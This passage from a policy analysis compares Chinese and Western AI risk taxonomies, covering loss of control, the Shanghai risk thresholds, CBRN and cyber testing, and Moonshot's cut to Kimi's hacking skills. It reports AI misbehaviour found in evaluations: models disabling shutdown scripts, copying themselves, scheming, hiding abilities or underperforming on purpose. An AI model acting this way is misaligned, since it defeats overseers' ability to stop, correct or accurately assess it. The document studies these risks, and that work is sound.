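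NIST's 2023 framework says that AI safety may involve the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected function, and that organisations should have a way to deactivate such systems. It therefore treats loss of control as part of general safety and provides a remedy, but does not list it as a separate harm. Only the October 2026 guidance on training incidents names it, as an "SI control incident".

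American legislation is more direct. California's SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, also points to a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

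Apollo reviewed 130 works and found that definitions varied as widely in English as Tsinghua's glossary suggests they do in Chinese. Some covered failures that already happen, and others only superintelligent AI. Apollo extracted twelve concrete scenarios and sorted them by how much harm they would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. The result was three degrees of severity, to which the Chinese and Western documents can be matched roughly:

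| Degree | Meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, but less than a national emergency | The incidents in TC260's box; many of NIST's control incidents |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people could contain with difficulty | SB 53; much of the Code's loss-of-control risk |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | The CAC commentary on threats to human survival; the extreme end of the Code's risk |

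The two traditions therefore agree more about the range of dangers than about when a developer must stop. The most useful Chinese document on when to stop comes from a laboratory, not from TC260.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. According to a Fudan University report on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), the framework has four classes of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Under the framework, developers identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate the model against them, then reduce and manage the risks they find.

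The thresholds are a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine management. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory bases this scheme on what it calls the "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety should advance together, like a diagonal line on a graph.

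The laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas that year. Four of the areas relate to loss of control: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The other three are cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. For each area, evaluators considered the deployment setting, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible.

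No model crossed a red line. The main results were:

- **AI research and cyber offence:** every model stayed below the yellow line.
- **Self-replication and deception:** most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reached the yellow zone.
- **Persuasion:** most models were in the yellow zone.
- **Biology and chemistry:** the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

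The self-replication result looks inconsistent with an earlier Chinese study. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba, when told to replicate and given the tools to do it, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. They declared that AI had crossed a red line. The Fudan result shows that the models could copy themselves, which matters if a criminal tells them to, but it is poor evidence that a model would do so unprompted. The two groups also set different thresholds for their red lines.

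The laboratory updated its evaluations to version 1.5 in February 2026, concentrating on five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The tests of AI research now covered how agents may go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools, which is a more realistic problem for current products than a sudden leap in intelligence.

Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform that covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its index for each risk combines a model's dangerous capabilities with the strength of its safeguards. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest loss-of-control score so far rose by 50% over a year, more than in any of the other three areas. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low scores.

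A 50% higher index does not mean that a disaster is 50% more likely. The index also tracks the worst model released to date, so it can never fall, even if most developers improve. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 is more informative about developers' progress. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed in July. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, although changes to the tests may explain some of the rise.

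Yang and colleagues doubt that thresholds can work for the most advanced AI. They accept the method for ordinary systems, but argue that a superintelligent AI would change the people who use it, so nobody could estimate the probabilities or draw a clear boundary around the risk. This warning is reasonable for emotional and social effects, which build up through interaction, but less convincing for self-replication or disabling a shutdown script, which testers can observe.

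### Thresholds at Chinese companies

No large Chinese AI company appears to have published thresholds like these by early December 2026. Zhipu has the clearest formal obligation to do so. It was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which called on developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. As of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not find such a framework from Zhipu.

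Safety testing has advanced faster than the publication of results. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek had outside evaluators test V4 Pro for the risk of loss of control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

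These steps are useful but don't replace a threshold. If an evaluation shows that a model sometimes hides its abilities, a company that set no limit in advance can decide afterwards that the result is acceptable. A threshold is especially important for open models, because a developer cannot recall them.

Commercial incentives help explain the gap. SCSP argues that a Chinese developer has more immediate reason to fear a politically sensitive answer than a future capability threshold, because the answer could jeopardise its business now. This fits the national standard, which tests chatbots for subversive content but not for resistance to shutdown.

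### Real concern or diplomacy

Some American observers think Beijing talks about loss of control mainly for diplomatic advantage. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said China had used earlier talks primarily to gather information about the United States, often sending foreign ministry officials without technical expertise. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a related suspicion that China uses safety talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls. This is plausible because the supply chain entry allows a diplomat to raise chip sales as a matter of AI safety.

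Where the official statements were made also gives the sceptics some support. MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, offers its collection as evidence that China wants to cooperate. But nearly all the government statements in it come from the United Nations, Davos, international conferences or documents addressed to other countries. In 2023, for instance, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". TC260's work has a diplomatic purpose too. In the English version of its introduction to the first framework, TC260 says that the document implements Xi's global initiative and promotes consensus among governments.

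Within China, loss of control often ranks below other concerns. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that Chinese specialists focus mainly on chip restrictions, filing requirements and content rules. The government also wants AI agents and devices to spread quickly, and aims for more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

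There is good evidence on the other side, some of it from settings where diplomacy matters less. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that meeting, warned a few months later of loss of control from self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His Politburo briefing is not public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that AI safety had entered high-level plans for public safety and emergencies.

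The May 2026 rules on agents are stronger evidence of official concern about loss of control than any speech, because they impose requirements on Chinese companies. Thorbecke also argues that a party determined to keep power has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody can control. This argument holds even if Chinese leaders privately consider human extinction far-fetched.

Officials' concern about agents and shutdown therefore looks real, though they give it less priority than political content and economic growth. There is less evidence that they are concerned about extinction, since the public warnings have not yet led to a required test or a limit on training. Their motives can also be both sincere and diplomatic, because a government that fears uncontrollable AI would want other countries to control theirs and would welcome credit for proposing it.

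The summits of 2026 fit this mixed picture. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. President Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to China's official account, the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This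 agreement resembles the promise Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It limits which decisions a government may hand to AI, but doesn't address a model that ignores an order to stop.

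## Weapons and cyberattack

Chinese and Western lists both now cover AI that helps people break into computers or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The two sides differ more in how they test for these harms than in which ones they list. Tests under China's national standard check what a model's answers contain, while those under the EU's Code of Practice and at the large Western labs try to measure what the model enables people to do.

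### Forbidden content and dangerous capability

A content test counts how many of a model's replies to testers' questions contain prohibited weapons knowledge. A capability test measures how the model changes what people can do. In its fullest form, testers give one group of people the model and a similar group only the ordinary internet, then compare the two groups' success rates on a task. The difference is the model's uplift.

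The two tests can disagree about a question as harmless as "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" A correct answer warns that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas.

- **Content test:** the answer names two common chemicals and explains that together they make a poison. A keyword filter for hazardous chemicals would probably flag it. A human judge might accept it as safety advice, depending on how strict the instructions are.
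- **Capability test:** suppose 96 people in 100 find the answer with a search engine and 98 in 100 find it with the chatbot. The uplift is two percentage points, for a fact that is printed on the bottle. The model passes easily.

A model that refused to answer would be safer by the content test, but the person cleaning the bathroom would be worse off.

The disagreement can also go the other way, because a test that scores each answer separately would miss help that builds up over many answers. Suppose a beginner asks why a laboratory culture died, and the model replies that the incubator was too warm. The reply contains nothing forbidden, and most people who ask are students or brewers, but weeks of such troubleshooting might get a beginner past the steps where beginners usually fail.

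Capability tests are slow and expensive, and testers can't ethically carry out the dangerous task in full, so they rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement. Content tests are cheap enough to repeat every month. Western labs use content checks too, mainly as safeguards. For example, xAI gave Grok 4 narrow filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute.

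### Weapons in the Chinese documents

In 2024, a TC260 safety standard for generative AI mentioned that people might use AI to create chemical or biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a later draft left this out. The reason may be that it didn't fit well in a document about what chatbots write, but that is a guess.

CAICT, the government research institute, did include hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark that year, as one of more than 20 items. It listed them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography in a subcategory for breaches of laws and regulations. CAICT later renamed the heading to refer to bottom lines or red lines.

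The grouping suits a regulator of online content, who has to remove all three. It is less useful for judging weapons risk, because a model that only names a poison might fail the same item as a model that could guide someone through making it. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast the grouping with President Biden's 2023 order, which focused on how much AI adds to what the internet already offers and weighed that against AI's help in defending against such weapons.

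Chinese officials were concerned about AI's capabilities as well as its content. TC260's first framework, released in September 2024, warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues had finished their analysis a few months earlier.

In 2025, Framework 2.0 went into more detail, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" (quoted in Sheehan and Singer). Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge gets out, which can happen even if the AI itself remains under human control. According to China Daily (2025), TC260 explained that developers often train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of these subjects. TC260 also said that extremists and terrorists could obtain the knowledge through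 retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering.

One of TC260's remedies was to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. This addresses only part of the threat, because a model can still retrieve a document it never saw in training. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the idea by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of models' training text. The models lacked the knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training, but they could still use the information when somebody supplied it. TC260's advice is therefore sound as one layer of protection, but guarding against retrieval requires another.

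The national standard GB/T 45654 has no entry for weapons, while Framework 2.0 names them as a harm. At best, the standard covers them only under other categories, since a tester could count instructions for making a weapon as terrorism or as other content that the law prohibits.

### How much help is too much

The Western documents set their limits by describing who receives help and how far it takes them:

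| Document | Who receives the help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater impact, at any stage from design to use |
| OpenAI, "High" | A novice | Meaningful progress towards creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert | A highly dangerous new kind of threat |
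| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (2025) | Someone with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |

The wording matters because the same model can help some people much more than others. Clear explanations of routine laboratory work might greatly improve a novice's chances of success but save a professional only a few hours. A model that provided this kind of help would reach OpenAI's "High" level but not its "Critical" level.

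Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* described the danger as a model assisting in an attack, and version 3.1 still lists CBRN as a form of misuse. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* instead first defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control, then derives its thresholds from them.

European law seems to be making these lists more alike. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, covers exactly the four risks the Code specifies: cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This is broader than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks three risks, no longer covers persuasion, and lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as an area for further research.

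All these thresholds allow for uncertain results. In 2025 several large developers released models with stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the report by the British think tank BISI. A content test can't produce an uncertain result, because the judge has to mark even a borderline answer as a pass or a fail.

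The deepest difference is probably in the treatment of refusals. GB/T 45654 treats declining a forbidden question as correct behaviour, whereas under the European Commission's Code a refusal may hide what the tester needs to measure. The Code requires providers, when testing, to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, for example by rewording prompts, adding tools or retraining it, and to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

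### Three kinds of cyber risk

Framework 3.0 divides the threat to cybersecurity into three entries, which correspond to different parts of the Western lists:

| Entry in Framework 3.0 | What it covers | Closest Western entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attack capability | People with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language, or build autonomous cyber weapons and spread them | Cyber offence in the Code; the labs' cyber thresholds |
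| Lagging defences | Protection built on fixed rules and known samples fails against attacks that adapt | The balance between offence and defence, which the Code treats as a source of risk |
| Autonomous attacks | An agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack a system | Mainly loss of control |

TC260's entry on attack capability is very close to the Code's, since both concern AI lowering the barrier to entry. But the Code covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, while TC260's description also fits smaller ones, such as a teenager using AI to deface a school website.

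The Western labs' thresholds are higher still and more specific, but the labs do not agree on them. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind set one threshold at help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic's scaling policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack.

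Under lagging defences, TC260 adds that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. This concern is about other countries as much as criminals. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not allege that anyone had used either against China. American officials had worried about the reverse a few years earlier, when an executive order restricting investment abroad cited the danger of improving the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", which include China.

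The autonomous attack entry would surprise a Western reader most, because it covers attacks that nobody intends. TC260 describes an agent that can access networks and files and run programs. If its constraints, isolation and monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to a real intrusion. The Code's entry on cyber offence concerns models that *enable* attacks, so a provider would more naturally assess this case as loss of control. TC260's placement has a practical advantage, since the victim's security staff need the same defences whether a person or an agent started the attack.

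### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

In October 2026, Moonshot, a Beijing company that releases open-weight models, published an unusually direct test of one remedy, which was to curb the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears of AI-driven hacking.

British and American government testers had already tested its previous model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

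While training the successor, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then measured the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, it had to make the target run code of its choosing within three attempts.

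| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The scores for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, because much of the skill evidently comes from programming ability. TC260's advice to exclude dangerous training data is therefore likely to work less well for hacking than for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts that a developer can leave out.

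Scores from different tests aren't interchangeable. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it failed to run code of its choosing in any of the government test's 41 tasks involving the software inside Google's Chrome browser. The best American models succeeded in about 20.

Moonshot justifies the cut by saying it does not want open models to push the frontier of hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

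This is a real threshold, but it rises whenever a closed model improves, so in principle it never rules out any fixed level of danger. It also treats equal ability as equal risk, although a closed model's owner can watch for attacks and suspend accounts, which Moonshot can't do once somebody has downloaded its weights. In Moonshot's favour, DeepSeek's open model had already scored higher on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers fairly little.

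### Open weights

Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks.

Removable safeguards also make content tests particularly weak evidence about open models. A developer can accurately report that its model declined every question about weapons, but a copy with the safeguards removed may answer them all.

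Framework 2.0 identified the danger of criminals retraining open models but offered little against it. Framework 3.0 sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open models, according to 央视新闻. That may restrain companies that build on these models, but voluntary guidance is unlikely to deter someone who retrains one to write malware.

The Code has no separate category for open weights. Its list of sources of systemic risk includes how a provider releases a model and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails. Its definition of a "model" also includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a provider planning an open release should assess the model with its safeguards removed as well as with them intact. This is better than a separate category, since open weights do no harm by themselves but make almost every form of misuse harder to stop.

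Some Chinese developers already act as if a similar rule applied to them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

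Specialised biological tools fall largely outside both systems. BISI reports that 23% of the best-performing ones have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Many of these tools produce molecular designs instead of text, so screening their output against a keyword list would find nothing. The Code covers only general-purpose models, and most of these tools are too narrow and too small to qualify.

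### Agreement on the danger, less on the test

Siddiqui and colleagues judged that by early 2024 China and the United States already agreed fairly closely about CBRN weapons, though American documents discussed them more often. The two countries have moved closer since. In March 2026, after talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Tsinghua CISS published essays on how terrorists and criminal groups could abuse advanced AI. The introduction describes the problem as a change in how people acquire technical ability and expertise, which is the reasoning behind a capability test.

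Chinese testing has changed faster for cyberattack than for weapons. Moonshot and Zhipu both measured what their models could do to real software and adjusted a release in response. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs comparable evaluations for biology and chemistry, but no large Chinese company has published a threshold in either field. This may be partly because a company that sells coding models already has the engineers and computers to test hacking ability, while a serious biology test needs outside specialists and a good deal of secrecy.

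None of this is yet part of the test that Chinese companies take before filing a chatbot with the regulator. GB/T 45654 also does not name hacking among its 31 risks. A model could therefore pass the test comfortably and still cross OpenAI's "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. A small, weak model that discusses Tiananmen freely would fail the test but would not concern Western safety teams.

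## Whether the differences come from threat models or values

Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 wrote increasingly detailed entries on weapons and on AI that escapes human control. Over the same years, the three entries about the state in China's national standard kept wording that mostly dates from 2016. Evidence about danger seems to lead to changes in some entries but not others, which is a clue to why the Chinese and Western lists differ.

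A threat model is a belief about who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and how likely it is. Suppose two committees both regard a chemical attack as a catastrophe, but one puts the chance that AI enables such an attack next year at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. The first committee will probably list the attack, and the two would write the same list if they agreed on the odds.

Suppose both committees know that a chatbot will give thousands of people an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings. One committee considers this a harm and the other a public service. Their disagreement is about values, so no forecast can settle it.

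The taxonomies could also differ without any disagreement about threat models or values. Institutions may list only the harms they have the power to act on, and drafters may copy from one another.

| Explanation | What the drafters disagree about | What should change a list |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | How likely a harm is | Evidence that both sides accept |
| Values | Whether an event is a harm, or how much it matters | New rulers, or rulers with new aims |
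| Institutions | Perhaps nothing, but they have different powers | A new mandate or a different author |
| Borrowing | Perhaps nothing, but they work from different texts | A new text to copy |

### Threat models: weapons and loss of control

The argument from threat models runs as follows:

1. Chinese and Western drafters both regard mass killing, and machines that nobody can stop, as terrible.
2. In early 2024, Chinese drafters thought both dangers more remote than their Western counterparts did.
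3. Tests and incidents over the next two years made the dangers look closer, and both sides could read the results.
4. The Chinese entries grew over the same period.

If all this is right, the earlier gap came from beliefs about likelihood, and evidence narrowed it.

The shared fear is documented in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed and which, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, acknowledged potentially catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Evidence has also fairly clearly influenced what each side tracks. TC260 attributes its examples of models disabling shutdown scripts to industry reports. NIST had no category for loss of control in 2024 but wrote guidance on "control incidents" in 2026. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes Chinese regulators as generally introducing rules when a need arises in practice.

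The claim about early 2024 is weaker. TC260 added, removed and restored a mention of chemical and biological weapons within months that year, and it's hard to think of evidence that would have made an attack seem likely, then unlikely, then likely again. The committee was probably deciding which document the subject belonged in. The first framework also mentioned AI seizing power before the incidents that TC260 now cites had happened. Evidence is therefore a better explanation for why these entries became concrete than for why they first appeared.

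Some Chinese experts describe a real change of outlook. Sheehan and Singer quote an explainer on Framework 2.0 by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Hong considered one of the most important updates to be that the framework had "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy. The first principle of TC260's Framework 3.0 includes risks to human survival among those that call for timely action.

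Two sides can agree about a danger and still disagree about how to respond. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

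Some of this may still reflect different threat models. Channel NewsAsia, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported that month that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while Americans are debating whether it could threaten humanity. But TC260 also calls innovation and development the first priority, which is a value judgment, so Beijing could accept all the American estimates of the danger and still refuse to slow down.

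Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), offers a finer prediction about when rivals will agree. Qi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, sorts AI risks by how severe they are and how easily people can identify them:

| | Easy to identify | Hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | Joint controls, even between rivals | Arms races and confrontation |
| Lower risk | Open cooperation | Caution and separate development |

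Two governments that distrust each other can still agree that a model disabled a shutdown script, because engineers can watch it happen. AI's effect on a society's attitudes is not directly observable in this way, because it builds up slowly and attitudes also change for many other reasons. This fits the fact that Chinese and Western taxonomies have converged more on observable model behavior than on gradual social effects.

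Qi's cases illustrate the scheme more than they test it, since Qi chose them as typical examples of each type. Qi also warns that a new technology can widen disagreement if governments see different kinds of risk in it. Qi thinks judgements of a risk's severity are partly objective, partly subjective and partly a product of society, shaped by science, culture, values, institutions and power, so a purely factual threat model may be rare.

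### Values: political content and the state

The argument from values needs only three steps:

1. Both sides can agree on what a chatbot said, and that it was accurate.
2. The answer may still count as a harm under the Chinese standard, while Western lists deliberately leave it out.
3. No further fact about the answer would change either verdict.

The history of the political entries supports this, since their main phrases barely changed in the shift from websites to chatbots. Evidence did have some effect, because the arrival of chatbots gave regulators a reason to copy old bans into new rules. But evidence can make this kind of harm seem more urgent without bearing on whether it is a harm.

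State surveillance is a similar case. Human Rights Watch reported on it in Xinjiang, but neither TC260's first framework nor the national standard has an entry for it.

If values drive an entry, new leaders should be able to alter it without new evidence. China has not changed leaders since it began writing AI policy, but the United States has. President Trump rescinded the order that contained President Biden's concern for workers. Six months later, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework. The evidence on these subjects had hardly changed.

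The same administration has since published new guidance on control incidents and on attacks against AI. American officials of both parties evidently regard these as dangers, but disagree about whether an AI framework should address diversity at all. This is roughly what one would expect if some categories depended on threat models and others on values.

Some of the American change is only in vocabulary. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most notable shift was in framing, as the new administration avoided the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Chip export controls and efforts to shape international standards continued under both presidents.

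*Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) found similar instability earlier. It compared 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with four national and 28 local Chinese ones, partly by counting words. Terms related to ethics became significantly rarer between Obama and Trump. They were more common in two congressional documents from Trump's first term than in his main executive order on AI. His administration also promoted AI with "American values", but its documents were inconsistent about whether privacy was one of them.

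How deep the Chinese values go is a separate dispute. Third Way, an American think tank, says President Xi Jinping "prizes regime preservation above all other goals". Hine and Floridi reject the popular idea of a clash of civilisations, because it projects today's politics and tensions into the future. They look further back instead, to two traditions:

- **The Protestant ethic**, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a devotion to individual work with religious roots. Hine and Floridi connect it with American trust in markets and dislike of regulation.
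- **Confucianism**, in which leaders guide people towards a harmonious society. They connect it with the Chinese emphasis on stability and with rules that treat the government rather like the head of a family.

They do not think these traditions are incompatible, since both aim at a flourishing society. They recommend value pluralism, under which governments accept one another's different approaches but agree on some shared limits. They don't extend this tolerance to the mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs, which they say no interpretation of "human values" can justify.

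This may fairly describe the general tone of each country's policy, but it predicts individual entries poorly. South Korea and Taiwan share much of the Confucian inheritance, and neither requires chatbots to protect a ruling party from criticism. Hine and Floridi themselves cite the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who thought rulers should be replaced if they endanger society's stability. A chatbot that applied this view to China's present government would risk breaching the first entry in the Chinese standard.

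The ruling party's aims explain the political entries more directly. But almost any entry, from unemployment to runaway machines, can be linked to preserving a regime. Sheehan and Singer, for example, suggest that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because it would also escape the party's control. Because the party's aims could account for almost any entry, they can't explain why the entry on loss of control changed so much while the political ones stayed the same.

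### Institutions: what each author can act on

Drafters who agreed about every danger and every value might still write different lists. A cybersecurity committee can require tests, filters and technical safeguards. A legislature can create rights that people enforce in court. A company can close accounts or delay a model, and it has to consider lawsuits. If each body mainly lists the harms it can act on, lists from two bodies in the same country should differ almost as much as lists from two countries.

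Taxonomies often omit a harm for reasons other than threat models or values. TC260 lists resistance to shutdown in its framework but not in the national standard it oversees. OpenAI moved persuasion from its frontier framework to its rules for customers. The EU's AI Act exempts national security largely because the treaties leave that subject to member states, so the exemption is weak evidence that European legislators consider spying harmless. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests after an excessively flattering update and a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

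Qiao-Franco and van Beek also caution against assuming that China's AI policy has a single author. They describe policymaking there as highly contested, with many actors involved despite the national government's influence. For most categories, then, the first thing to check is which body wrote the list and what it was for.

This explanation is weaker for abuse by the state. TC260 works under a regulator that answers to the same leadership as the police, so it could hardly list police abuse as a harm. But a lack of power evidently doesn't stop it from naming a state, since it has no power over foreign governments either and still lists them as wrongdoers in its entries on cognitive warfare and supply chains. The leadership also sets TC260's purpose, so the committee's narrow remit may itself express a value.

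A general AI law would be a better test, because a legislature can bind the police as well as companies. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that earlier plans for such a law had given way to more pressing economic problems. If the law restrained officials' use of AI and gave people a remedy, TC260's silence would seem more likely to reflect its remit. If it didn't, values would be the more likely explanation, although China's legislature also answers to the Party.

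### Borrowing: the same words in several lists

Copying a category from an existing text takes much less work than surveying the harms that AI might do, so a category that appears in two taxonomies may not reflect a shared fear or value. A category may also be missing only because the source text lacked it.

Hine and Floridi used software to compare local Chinese AI plans with a 2017 national action plan and found plenty of copying. They counted 418 similar phrases, after excluding 126 that said only "by 2020". A match could be as short as four Chinese characters, so the total probably includes a lot of official boilerplate. Longer passages are better evidence of copying, such as the section on healthcare research that Shenzhen and Nansha copied wholesale. Hine and Floridi wonder whether some local plans were mainly a way to show loyalty to the Party.

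Ideas also spread between countries. Siddiqui and colleagues found a Tencent white paper that referred to the model evaluations under way in the United States. OpenAI's document on its regulatory obligations covers exactly the four risks that the EU's Code specifies.

The phrase "trustworthy AI" appeared in an American executive order in February 2019, in EU guidelines that April, in principles from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in May, and in the title of another American order in December 2020. How the phrase spread is hard to trace, but its meaning varied. The European and OECD texts called for AI that deserves trust because it respects human rights, while the later American order mostly aimed to increase public trust in AI so that people would use it more.

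Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compared Chinese and European AI ethics principles and found that the two sets look alike at first but differ significantly in inspiration and attitude (summarised in Wright, 2022, *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science*). So when a Chinese and a Western taxonomy list the same harm, that is weak evidence that the values behind them match.

Borrowing explains wording well, and it could explain part of the convergence on loss of control, since TC260's shutdown example closely resembles American experiments. But borrowing alone doesn't explain why drafters left some entries out, so something else must guide what they choose. TC260 could have copied the EU's bans on social scoring and on predicting individuals' crimes, which have been public since 2024. American and European drafters could have copied the Chinese entry on harming the national image.

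### The same incident file

A thought experiment can help to separate the explanations. Suppose Chinese and Western drafters receive the same file of five incidents, accept every fact in it, and must decide what to add to their lists. Their existing documents suggest roughly what they would do:

| Incident | Chinese drafters | Western drafters | Likely reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
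| An agent disables its shutdown script to finish a job | List it | List it | Little difference |
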